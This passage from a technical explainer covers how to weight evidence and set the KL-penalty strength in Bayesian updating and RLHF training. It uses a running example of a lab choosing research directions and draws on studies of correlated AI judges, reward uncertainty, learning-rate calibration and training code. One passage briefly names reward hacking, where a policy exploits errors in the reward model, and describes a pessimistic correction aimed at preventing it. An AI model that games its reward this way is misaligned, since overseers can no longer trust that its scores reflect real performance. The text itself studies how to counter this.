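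The lab may use early results to decide which direction to pilot next. It can still apply Bayes' rule without correction, because the probability of a score does not depend on why the lab ran the pilot. The choice of pilot does affect how quickly the lab learns. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) studies an experimenter who wants to become confident about which option is best. Thompson sampling serves this purpose badly because it ends up testing the apparent leader almost every time, so it takes a huge number of tests to rule out the alternatives.

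Russo's remedy is to pick a leader and a challenger and toss a coin to decide which to test. The posterior probability that a wrong option is best then falls exponentially with the number of tests. With a fair coin, the exponent is at least half the best that any testing plan can achieve. The proof assumes fairly strong conditions on the prior.

Russo gives each option its own unknown value instead of assuming that one is good and the rest are equal. This is more realistic for research directions and makes a large difference to the lab's confidence. Suppose the lab starts with no opinion about the value of B or C, then runs ten pilots of each, with σ at 0.5. The pilots average 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. The lab's belief about how much better C is then follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 2σ²/n = 0.05, so B still has a 9% chance of being better. If exactly one of the two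 were good, with an advantage of 0.5, the same scores would favor C by 6 nats and leave B only a 0.2% chance, because that assumption rules out B being nearly as good as C or slightly better.

In Russo's setting, the human prior no longer works as a simple multiplier either. The lab would have to turn the experts' 0.60 for A into beliefs about how well each direction would score, and a record of choices gives little information about those scores. Getting those beliefs wrong may do little harm, though. Fox and colleagues point out that confusing two nearly equal actions loses little reward, and that noise rarely hides a large difference. The harmful errors come when the difference is about as large as the noise.

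### Correlated pilots

Ten pilots of C run by one researcher, with one dataset and one set of habits, share some of their errors. The shared part does not average out. If every pair of pilots of a direction has correlation ρ, the effective number of outcomes is

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten pilots with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent pilots. The formula for β still holds with n_eff in place of n, so β should be 0.185 instead of 0.05, which lowers C's probability from 0.99 to 0.56. More pilots of the same kind barely help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

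Errors common to all four directions, such as a lenient grader adding 0.2 to every score, cancel out when each direction has the same number of pilots. The lab should therefore spread each direction's pilots over several researchers, each of whom works on all four directions.

Graders can be a source of correlation too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to judge which of two responses was better, on examples with trusted answers. Five small open models, run with two prompts each, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as 1.4 independent judges.

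Other measurements also show that adding AI judges to a panel soon brings little benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about 2.2 effective votes, with 90% of this coming from the first five, and that no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.71, which limits a panel of any size to between 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes.

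Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation changes conclusions. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found one system significantly better than the other, while a test that counted each example once did not. Adding five of the weaker open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. A majority vote of the three best frontier models was still more accurate than a vote of the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

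The effective number describes how uncertain an average is, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. A single value of ρ can miss this loss of reliability, so a lab also needs some cases where it knows the right answer.

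### Selective reporting

Fox and colleagues adopted their gradual schedule because the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Economists call this selection effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

Suppose C's team reports one pilot with a score of 0.8. If ordinary directions average μ0 = 0.25, good ones average μ1 = 0.75, and σ is 0.5, this score is 0.6 nats of evidence for C. But suppose the team ran five pilots and reported only the best. The best of five averages 0.83 for an ordinary direction and 1.33 for a good one, so 0.8 is below average even for an ordinary direction. Using the likelihood for the best of five, the same score is 1.28 nats of evidence against C.

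Changing β can't fix this, because β changes how much a score counts and the error is in the sign. To calculate the right likelihood, the lab has to know how many pilots each team ran, including the ones it left out. A team can stop when its results look good, as long as it reports all of them, because the likelihood of a given set of scores doesn't depend on why the team stopped. The lab also has to count each result only once, which is harder in training runs that go over the same data repeatedly.

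### Reward models as summaries of human comparisons

In RLHF, the reward is an estimate from a finite number of human comparisons. A standard reward model gives each text a single number, with no indication of how many relevant comparisons support it. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this as neglecting the uncertainty that comes from finite training data, and studies models that also predict an upper and a lower bound. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits a Gaussian distribution over the roughly 512 parameters of the reward model's final layer, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for next.

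The number of comparisons behind a score depends on what the model assumes. A reward model assumes that all responses lie on one scale, so every comparison involving a response helps to place it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) contrasts this with a general preference model, which allows people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so it must learn each pair separately. If the lab collected five comparisons for each of the six pairs of directions, a reward model would use 15 comparisons to place each direction, while the general model would have only five for each pair. The reward model's extra evidence is valid only if people's preferences do fit a single scale.

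Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far M comparisons can justify moving from the prior. They limit the KL divergence to a budget K instead of multiplying it by β. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. They prove that no policy can gain more than

s × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

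over the prior, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Both limits come from selection. With a budget of K, a policy can do about as well as someone who picks the best of e^K samples from the prior. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so there are at most 2M candidates about which the model knows anything. A response that nobody compared keeps the average reward as its estimate, just as an untested direction keeps its prior. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like the logarithm of M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks optimizing errors in the reward model.

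They tested the dependence on M with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then measured the largest gain in true reward from selecting with each one. For the smallest model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the preferences were noisy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiments reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model and used no human preferences, so they don't show what a full training run would do.

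If rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy is s²/(2β²) nats from the prior, so a budget of ln M nats corresponds to a KL weight of β = s/√(2 ln M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lowers β from 0.28s to 0.20s, whereas 500 times as many pilots in the lab would divide β by 500. The lab's pilots all concern the same four directions, while the additional comparisons in this experiment concerned new prompts and new responses. They gave the model more candidates to choose from but little more evidence about any one response, and the best candidate improves very slowly as the number of candidates grows.

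Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, include the uncertainty about each reward in the objective. For an output whose reward has mean μ and variance v, they derive two possible replacements for the reward. Averaging exp(r/β) over the possible rewards, as K-learning does, gives μ + v/(2β). Assuming that an adversary picks the rewards, and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the expected distribution, gives μ − v/(2β). They favor the second rule for preventing reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model.

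The lab can compare these rules with Bayes' rule in a case where direction C has one pilot, each other direction has two, and the mean scores are unchanged.

| Treatment of the uncertainty | Probability of C |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore it, with β = 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Add v/(2β) to each score | 0.66 |
| Subtract v/(2β) from each score | 0.21 |
| Bayes' rule, one direction good | 0.28 |

Bayes' rule is closer to the pessimistic rule here because C's only pilot went well, and one good pilot is weaker evidence than two. If the pilot had gone badly, Bayes' rule would have discounted that result too, while the pessimistic rule would have lowered C further.

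The two rules agree exactly if the lab measures scores from μ0 and gives each direction its own weight, β = σ²/(nΔ), using that direction's n. The variance v of a direction's mean score is σ²/n, so the penalty v/(2β) is always Δ/2, the distance from μ0 to m. Pessimism is therefore justified in the lab's case as a correction for the luck an ordinary direction may have, but using a single β for all directions makes the correction the wrong size.

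Hahami and colleagues also show that their pessimistic formula covers the usual ways of combining scores from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained to score the same outputs. A very large β gives the average score, and a β near zero gives the lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Developers usually tune that multiplier by hand. The paper offers a derivation but no experiments, and the formula is only as good as the estimate of the variance, which is typically off by about 71% with five models. Models trained on the same comparisons may also share errors, which would make their scores too similar and the variance too small.

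## Setting the weight when the likelihood is unknown

The formula β = σ²/(nΔ) works only if the lab knows how probable each pilot score would be for a good direction and for an ordinary one. For many rewards, the lab doesn't know this. If a panel grades each pilot from 1 to 10, for example, nobody knows how much more often good directions get an 8. The Bayesian reading gives little help here, as Korbak and colleagues concede. Statisticians who face the same problem in other settings estimate the weight from the data, derive it from a guarantee about future results, or, especially in clinical trials, state a prior's strength as a number of patients.

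### Why ordinary updating cannot find the weight

Putting a prior on β and updating it on the pilots doesn't work, as Martin and Syring (2022) explain in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*. A Gibbs posterior is about the value that minimizes an expected loss, and multiplying every loss by 100 doesn't change that value. The data therefore carry no direct information about the multiplier. In the lab's case, C has the best mean score whatever β is.

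Martin and Syring also don't accept coherence as a sufficient reason to use a Gibbs posterior. They judge the posterior by how often inferences from it are correct, and the usual test is coverage. A 95% credible interval is a range to which the posterior gives 95% probability, and its coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value.

Suppose the lab assumes that C's pilot scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the true standard deviation is 1. If the lab has no prior opinion about C's true mean, its 95% interval after n pilots is the average score plus or minus 0.98/√n. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Multiplying the assumed log-likelihood by (0.5/1)² = 0.25 doubles the interval's width and restores 95% coverage.

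After two rounds with Δ = 0.5, the same correction raises β from 0.25 to 1, which changes the lab's choice from C back to A.

### Four ways to estimate the learning rate

The lab found the multiplier of 0.25 only because the example gave the true noise. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes four methods that estimate the multiplier from data.

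SafeBayes, by Grünwald and van Ommen, takes a prior, a loss and a sequence of observations. For each candidate learning rate between 0 and 1, it goes through the observations in order. At each step, it updates on the observations so far and averages the hypotheses' losses on the next observation, weighted by the posterior. It returns the rate with the lowest total loss.

Scoring one hypothesis at a time matters when every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the lab considers only success rates of 20% and 80% for C, and the true rate is 50%. An even mixture of the two predicts perfectly, so a method that scored averaged predictions would reward a posterior that never settled on either. Ordinary Bayesian updating would instead become too confident in one of them. After 100 pilots, the numbers of successes and failures typically differ by about ten. Each extra success or failure shifts the log odds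 by ln 4 = 1.39 nats, so the lab would favor one false hypothesis over the other by 14 nats.

Information matching, by Holmes and Walker, chooses the rate at which one observation moves the prior equally far, on average, in an ordinary Bayesian update on data from the fitted model and in a generalized update on the actual data. The method measures movement by the average squared change in the slope of the log-density. The rate is the square root of the ratio of the average movement under the model to the average movement on the actual data, both computed at a rate of 1. For C's scores, this ratio is at least 0.25 whatever the lab's prior, so the rate is at least 0.5. The interval is then still too narrow, with a coverage of at most 83%.

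Lyddon and colleagues set the rate with the loss-likelihood bootstrap, which gives the observations random weights, finds the value that minimizes the weighted loss, and repeats. The spread of these values measures the estimate's actual uncertainty. The rate is then set to give the Gibbs posterior the same information as that spread. For large samples and one unknown, this rate is the loss's average curvature divided by its average squared slope, both at the best value. For C, the assumed loss is 2(θ − x)², where x is a score and θ is the candidate mean. Its curvature is 4 and its average squared slope is 16, so the rate is 0.25, which is correct.

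Syring and Martin's coverage calibration chooses a learning rate by aiming for a target coverage, such as 95%. It resamples the original dataset with replacement many times, computes a credible region from each new dataset, and finds the share of regions that contain the estimate from the original data. It lowers the rate if this share is below the target and raises it if the share is above, until the two match. Each rate tried requires a new set of posteriors.

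All four need enough data to estimate the noise. With two pilots of each direction, the estimated noise variance is typically off by about 71%, and the error carries over to β. With ten pilots of each, the error falls to about 24%.

### How the four methods compare

Wu and Martin first simulated the normal example above, with 1,000 datasets for each setting. All four methods did well when the assumed noise was close to the true noise. As the difference grew, coverage under SafeBayes and information matching soon fell far below 95%, while coverage under the bootstrap method and coverage calibration stayed close to 95%.

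The next experiment fitted linear regressions with four coefficients to between 100 and 400 observations. The model assumed constant noise variance, but the actual variance depended on one of the predictors. When the violation was severe, only coverage calibration reached 95% coverage. Noise with heavier tails than the model assumed caused much less trouble for every method.

The estimates were about equally accurate with every method, because the rate mostly changed how confident the posterior was. With 100 or more observations for four coefficients, the data outweigh a typical prior at any reasonable rate. The lab has few pilots and a strong prior, so its choice of rate also affects which direction ranks first.

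Wu and Martin's last problem was to estimate the smallest improvement in a medical measurement at which patients report feeling better. The results are a reason for caution about relying on the rate at all. When the assumed curve relating improvement to patients' reports was badly wrong, all four methods did poorly. Even with a milder error, coverage fell as the sample grew, because the intervals shrank around a wrong value.

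Wu and Martin then replaced the curve with a loss that counts the patients a cutoff misclassifies. Coverage calibration now reached 95% coverage at every sample size, while SafeBayes still chose rates that were too large. The other two methods could not be compared because they need a smooth loss. So the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of rate. If the lab's panel rewards well-written reports instead of promising results, no β will make the posterior trustworthy. Coverage calibration did best overall, but Wu and Martin note that no formal proof shows it works.

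### Newer methods

Coverage calibration takes a lot of computation, which has led to methods that need less. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a rate that takes one calculation, dividing the total curvature of the loss by its total squared slope. With one unknown, this equals the bootstrap rate. With two unknowns whose observations have variances of 1 and 5, the bootstrap formula averages the inverse variances and gives 0.6, while Onizuka's gives 2/(1 + 5) = 0.33. The right rates for the two unknowns are 1 and 0.2, so no single rate suits both, but Onizuka's lower rate of 0.33 is less likely to make the posterior overconfident.

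Onizuka repeated the mildest version of Wu and Martin's regression test with uneven noise. The table shows how often 95% credible regions contained the true coefficients.

| Observations | Bootstrap rate | Onizuka's rate | Ordinary Bayes, constant noise assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 45.3% | 91.9% | 81.1% |
| 400 | 71.6% | 93.6% | 77.4% |
| 1,000 | 78.6% | 92.2% | 77.1% |

On data about 88 house sales near Boston, coverage calibration chose a rate of 0.55, Onizuka's formula chose 0.71 and the bootstrap formula chose 1.20. The methods can disagree by a factor of two, and with real data nobody knows which is right. Coverage calibration took 132 seconds and Onizuka's method took 0.2 seconds. On a larger dataset, coverage calibration took 26 minutes and Onizuka's method took 2 seconds.

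In *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023) change the loss so that a rate of 1 is correct. They take the average slope of the original loss at each candidate value, square it, divide by the estimated variance of the slopes, and multiply by half the number of observations. They also add a term that accounts for how that variance changes between candidates. For C's scores the new loss is n(θ − r̄)²/(2s²), where r̄ is the mean score and s² is the variance of the actual scores. The lab's wrong assumption about the noise cancels out. A rate of 1 is guaranteed to be correct only for large samples.

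The approach is not coherent, because the variance estimate uses all the data at once. Frazier and colleagues say that no existing method for calibrating Gibbs posteriors is coherent. A lab that estimates β from its pilots therefore gives up coherence, the property from which Bissiri and colleagues derived the exponential form of the update. This is usually worth it, because coherence alone doesn't determine β.

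Some models take hours to fit, which rules out most of these methods. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) addresses this problem for a model of how word meanings change over time. Zafar and Nicholls simulate new data from the fitted model and compare how well the model fits the simulated and the real data. An overfitted model fits the real data unusually well compared with the simulated data, and lowering the learning rate reduces that fit. They choose the lowest rate that a test does not reject at the 10% level. This improved predictions in all their examples, but they describe the work as exploratory and note that it is easy to construct cases where the method fails.

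Another approach is to set some data aside. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, compute a posterior from one part of the data at each possible rate, then measure how well each posterior predicts the rest. They use this score as the likelihood for the rate in an ordinary Bayesian update, which gives a probability distribution over rates.

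In the simplest example, the prior is centered on 0 with a variance of 1, and the learning rate sets how much weight the training data's mean gets. If that mean is 2 and the held-out data show that the true value is 1, the best weight is 0.61. If the training mean is −1 and the true value is 1, the best weight is zero, so the method discards the training data.

Lee and colleagues give two ways of scoring the set-aside data. Scoring all of it jointly favors rates at which the posterior covers the true value, and some uncertainty about the rate remains however much data the lab sets aside. Scoring each observation separately favors rates that predict well, and usually settles on one rate as the data grow, though that rate can be infinite, which means ignoring the prior. Separate scoring therefore suits a lab that wants to forecast pilot scores, and joint scoring suits one that wants to know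 how good a direction is. Both require setting pilots aside, and a lab with two pilots of each direction has too few to do that.

### What a guarantee implies about β

A lab may care more about avoiding bad choices than about having accurate beliefs. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a lower bound on a policy's true expected reward, and the bound includes the KL penalty.

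Suppose every pilot score lies between 0 and 1 and the lab runs n independent pilots of each direction. Let r(x) be a direction's true mean and r̂(x) its pilot mean. The derivation has three steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray, implies that exp[(r̂(x) − r(x))/β] averages at most exp[1/(8nβ²)] over possible pilot results.
2. The lab fixed its human prior before the pilots, so the same limit holds after averaging over directions with weights π0(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, this average is at most 1/δ times the limit.
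3. The evidence lower bound applies to any quantity in the exponent. Here it shows that the expected value of (r̂ − r)/β under a policy π, minus KL(π, π0), is at most the logarithm of the average in step 2.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives, for every policy at once,

true expected reward ≥ expected pilot reward − β × KL(π, π0) − β ln(1/δ) − 1/(8nβ)

The first two terms on the right are the KL-penalized objective, and the other two don't depend on the policy. So at a given β, π* has the best guarantee, and this doesn't require a likelihood. The lab can choose its policy after seeing the pilots, but it has to fix β beforehand or accept a slightly weaker guarantee for trying several values.

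A large β makes the penalty terms large, and a small β makes the last term large. The best compromise is

β = 1/√(8n × [KL(π, π0) + ln(1/δ)])

The table applies this to the policy of always choosing C, which is 2.303 nats from the human prior. All columns use δ = 0.05 and a pilot mean that stays at 0.8, and the Gaussian column uses σ = Δ = 0.5.

| Pilots of each direction | β from the guarantee | β from the Gaussian formula | Guaranteed expected reward |
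| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.25 | none |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.75 |

β falls as 1/√n under the guarantee but as 1/n under the Gaussian formula, because the formula assumes the lab knows the good direction's advantage, Δ, which stays the same as pilots accumulate. The guarantee has to hold for any advantage, including one about as small as the remaining error in the pilot means, σ/√n. Substituting Δ = σ/√n into the formula σ²/(nΔ) gives σ/√n. The 1/n rate is therefore right if the lab knows Δ, and 1/√n is the cautious choice otherwise.

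### Learning from past decisions

Often the only outcome data come from decisions people have already made. Suppose the lab has a record of 100 past projects, which its experts chose in the proportions of the human prior, about 60 of A, 25 of B, 10 of C and 5 of D. For each project, the record has no result for the directions the experts did not choose.

The usual remedy is to divide each result by the probability that the experts chose that direction. A result for C then counts ten times, because the experts chose C one time in ten. This is correct on average but noisy, because the estimated value of always choosing C depends on only ten projects.

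With the experts' policy as the prior, the KL divergence measures this scarcity. A policy that always picks one direction has a KL divergence of ln(1/π0) nats from the prior, where π0 is the prior probability of that direction. The number of relevant results is therefore the length of the record times exp(−KL), which for C is 100 × exp(−2.303) = 10. The penalty discourages policies that have few relevant results in the record.

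The guarantee carries over if the lab caps the weights at M. When rewards are never negative, the cap makes the estimates too low on average, so the lower limit remains valid. The last term becomes M²/(8Nβ), where N is the number of decisions in the record. With M = 10, a record of 1,000 decisions gives the same last term as ten pilots of each direction, or 40 pilots in total. Bounds that use the typical variation of the weights instead of the largest weight are tighter. The method also requires the probability of each human choice, which for most records the lab can only estimate by imitation training.

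### How much data a given β requires

The guarantee above covers one decision. For many-step decisions, Liu shows that the error of a policy learned from N samples of every action in every situation is, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of

√(H³/N) and H³/(βN)

where H is the effective number of steps. The error changes from the slower rate to the faster one when N is about H³/β². In Liu's simulations, with N ranging from 100 to 30 million, the measured error stayed within a factor of 3.6 of this formula.

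The error does not include the reward lost to the penalty. In the single-decision case, always choosing C scores 0.8 − 2.303β on the penalized objective. The optimum cannot score lower, so its expected reward is at least 0.8 − 2.303β. The possible loss grows with the logarithm of 1/π0(C), so it would be three times as large if the experts had given C a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in ten.

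For multi-step problems with a uniform prior, Liu gives the corresponding loss as β × H × ln(number of actions). This loss does not shrink as N grows if β is fixed, but it shrinks as fast as the estimation error if β is proportional to 1/√N. Shrinking β faster helps little, because the estimation error still falls only as 1/√N. Liu's two results suggest the same scaling as the PAC-Bayes limit.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies learning from a fixed record of decisions. It guarantees a policy within ε of the penalized optimum from a number of recorded sequences proportional to C*/(βε). C* is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in some situation and how often that action appears in the record for that situation. For the lab, with the experts' choices as the record, C* is 1.5 at β = 1, 4.2 at β =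 0.25 and 8.7 at β = 0.1. It grows because a smaller β moves the policy toward directions that the record rarely covers. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 therefore raises the amount of data the guarantee requires about fivefold.

The simpler algorithm's guarantee also contains a factor of exp[H(H + 1)/β], which is about 10¹³ for five steps at β = 1. A second algorithm removes this factor by lowering its estimates where it has little data. The KL penalty alone gives the faster rate in ε, but the guarantee then requires an impractical amount of data.

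A record can also lack the most important information. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes tasks in which each difficulty becomes visible only after the solver has overcome the previous one, as in a long proof. If the starting policy gets past each difficulty one time in eight, it gets past five in a row once in 32,768 attempts. Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that a learner that samples only from the starting policy may improve no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of samples. A learner that keeps sampling from its own updated policy improves much faster, because each update makes the next difficulty easier to reach.

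The limit holds however the learner uses its samples, but the setting is idealized, with a uniform starting policy and smooth rewards.

### Counting expert opinion as observations

Neither the learning-rate methods nor the guarantees measure how much the experts know. Clinical trials have a simple way to state this. If doctors expect a treatment to work in 30% of patients, the statistician asks how many patients' results that opinion is worth. An opinion worth ten patients counts as three successes and seven failures, and the new results are added to them. The number of imagined patients, m, is called the prior effective sample size, and the revised estimate is

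(m × prior rate + new successes)/(m + new patients)

Suppose the lab's experts expect C's pilots to succeed 30% of the time, and 12 of 20 pilots succeed. If the experts' opinion counts as much as m = 10 pilots, the new estimate is 15/30 = 0.50. If m = 100, the estimate is 42/120 = 0.35. The opinion and the pilot results have equal weight when m equals the number of pilots run, which is 20 here.

m can be estimated from the experts' track record. An opinion worth m trials corresponds to a beta distribution of beliefs with variance p(1 − p)/(m + 1), where p is the expected rate. If the experts' past estimates near 30% have typically been off by 14 percentage points, their opinion is worth about 10 trials. For it to be worth 100, their typical error would have to be about 4.6 points. Recording more of the experts' choices would not raise m.

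The estimate depends only on the ratio of m to the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.1 with a prior worth 10 trials (m = 10) gives 0.35 after 12 successes in 20 pilots, the same as a learning rate of 1 with m = 100. The stated confidence differs, however. The first setting counts the 20 pilots as two, so the lab is as confident as if it had seen 12 trials, compared with 120 for the second.

### Checking for conflict between prior and data

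Before combining the experts' opinion with the pilots, the lab can check whether the two are compatible by calculating how probable a result at least as extreme as the actual one would be if the prior were right. The probability of 12 or more successes in 20 is 6.8% if the experts' 30% is worth 10 trials and 1.0% if it is worth 100. The pilots therefore conflict clearly with the 100-trial prior but only mildly with the 10-trial one.

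A failed check does not show whether the prior or the pilot data is at fault. The experts may be overconfident, or the pilots may have been easier than the real projects. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a prior is right, because vague priors rarely fail. For example, a uniform prior over success rates gives 12 or more successes a probability of 43%.

A fixed rule for responding to conflict can also make the estimate jump. Suppose the lab treats the experts' opinion as worth 100 trials, but cuts it to 10 whenever the check gives less than 5%. Ten successes pass the check, at 6.4%, and the estimate is 0.33. Eleven fail it, at 2.7%, and the estimate becomes 0.47, which is too large a change for one extra success. Mixing the prior with a uniform distribution avoids the jump because the experts' opinion then loses weight gradually.

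Another option is to estimate the prior's strength from the new data. In a power prior, an exponent of 0.1 on an old trial with 100 patients makes it count as 10 patients, and the statistician can treat the exponent as unknown. Lee and colleagues describe a result by Shen and others, who showed that the estimated exponent falls to zero if both datasets grow in proportion and the true rates in the two groups differ. With enough data, even a small difference therefore leads the method to discard the old trial, though a small bias may matter little in practice.

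### What each method requires

| Method | What the lab supplies | What the method optimizes or matches | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeBayes | Prior, loss, results in sequence | Loss on the next result | Too confident when the model was badly wrong |
| Information matching | Prior, smooth loss, fitted model | Expected size of the update | Corrects only partly for understated noise |
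| Bootstrap rate or Onizuka's formula | Smooth loss, enough results to estimate noise | Spread of the estimate | One rate for unknowns with different noise |
| Coverage calibration | Prior, loss, target coverage, many refits | Share of regions containing the estimate | Slow, with no proof that it works |
| Set-aside data | Results to spare, a model that predicts them | Fit to the set-aside results | Wasteful with few results |
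| PAC-Bayes limit | Bounded rewards, a prior fixed in advance | Guaranteed expected reward | No probability that a direction is best |
| Pseudo-observations | Expected success rates, the experts' track record | Nothing, as the lab states the strength itself | Depends on a good track record |

The first five methods estimate how far to trust the outcomes, and the last one specifies how far to trust the experts. The lab needs both numbers. Ten pilots of each direction would give a usable estimate of the noise, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether the experts' opinion should count as much as ten trials or a hundred, because they test that opinion on only four directions. To find out, the lab would have to compare its experts' past predictions with the results of many earlier projects.

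## What training runs do to the update

A well-chosen β defines the target, π*, but a training run can end elsewhere because its method misses part of the target or counts the same outcomes several times. Many developers also set β to zero, and some models have improved when trained on rewards that carried no information.

### Approaching the target

Policy-gradient training draws outputs from the current model and makes each one more or less probable according to its score. With the KL penalty, the score of an output x is

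r(x) − β ln[π(x)/π0(x)]

and training raises the probability of outputs that score above the average. At the start π equals π0, so the lab's scores are the pilot means, and probability moves away from A. As C becomes more common than it was among the experts, the penalty lowers its score, while A's score rises. At π* every direction has the same score, which is 0.443 at β = 0.25, and training has no reason to change anything. This process minimizes KL(π, π*).

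Reward-weighted supervised training minimizes KL(π*, π) by imitating weighted samples from the human prior. It works poorly when a few outputs have most of the weight. The effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures this concentration. If the lab drew 1,000 proposals from its experts, the effective sample size would be about 440 at β = 0.25 and 130 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, it falls to 100, the number of proposals that are for C. If only one output in 10,000 were good, almost every sample would be wasted. Policy-gradient training suffers less from this once it has started to succeed, because good outputs then become more common in its samples.

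Sampling methods leave the model unchanged. Rejection sampling, the keep-or-discard procedure, would keep 24% of the lab's draws at β = 0.25 and 11% at β = 0.1. For long tasks the share can be tiny. Sequential Monte Carlo, the technique behind Agentic Monte Carlo, spreads the discarding over the steps of a task by duplicating copies of the model with high weights and dropping those with low weights. The weights depend on a value function V, the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) from the current situation. Each step adds the reward received, divided by β, plus the change in V to the logarithm of a copy's weight, so copies with improving prospects gain weight. With enough copies, the survivors follow π* as closely as desired, but a small number of copies will miss rare approaches.

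### What each order of the KL divergence loses

If the model can represent π* exactly, minimizing either divergence leads to it. Otherwise the order decides which outputs are lost.

Suppose a research plan has a direction and a method, and π* strongly favors direction C with simulations and direction B with field trials. The other two combinations are nearly worthless. Suppose also that the policy must choose the direction and the method independently.

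| Plan | π* | Lowest KL(π, π*) | Lowest KL(π*, π) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C with simulations | 0.49 | 0.953 | 0.25 |
| B with field trials | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| C with field trials | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| B with simulations | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.25 |

Policy-gradient training minimizes KL(π, π*), and the resulting policy almost never proposes one of the two good plans. Which plan it keeps depends on where training starts. Reward-weighted training minimizes KL(π*, π), and the resulting policy proposes both good plans, but half of all its proposals are worthless. A lab that wants one sound plan would prefer the first policy, but a lab that wants a list of ideas would not get B with field trials from it, although the prior and the outcomes together support that plan as much as the one the policy kept.

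*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives a third method from the fact that, at the optimum, β log(π*/π0) equals the reward minus a constant. The method fits this equation by least squares. It reaches the same target if the model can represent that target, and a different approximation otherwise. It has not yet been tested at large scale.

Sources disagree about which KL divergence standard reinforcement learning minimizes. Fan says it minimizes KL(π*, π), as reward-weighted training does, while Korbak et al. and Zhang say it minimizes KL(π, π*). The latter is correct for the exact penalized objective, which equals β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). A particular program may minimize something else, depending on its code.

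### The penalty in real training code

Programs estimate the KL penalty from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that common ways of estimating it push the model in the wrong direction. One estimator is the logarithm of π/π0 for each sampled word. Another adds π0/π − 1, which averages zero and reduces noise. Both give the right penalty on average. A program can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss, which training reduces directly.

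| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain logarithm | Correct on average, stable | No effect on average, only noise; often unstable |
| Lower-noise version | Wrong on average, training collapsed | Wrong on average, but stable |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination. Adding the plain logarithm to the loss has the same effect as setting β to zero and adding noise, whatever value of β the developer chooses.

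GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, usually uses the lower-noise version in the loss. This version penalizes KL(π0, π) one word at a time, with the human prior first. Training was stable, but the correct version did better. Its average relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05 was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

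With the order reversed, the optimum also loses the form of Bayes' rule. For a single choice like the lab's, it becomes

π(x) = π0(x) × β/(λ − r(x))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1 this gives A a probability of 0.10 and C 0.81, whereas the Bayesian formula gives A 0.01 and C 0.87. A survives because the reversed penalty is severe for dropping something the experts often choose. A lab that calculated β from the number and noise of its pilots would therefore get the wrong answer if its training code used the GRPO version.

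### Fan's matched-budget experiments

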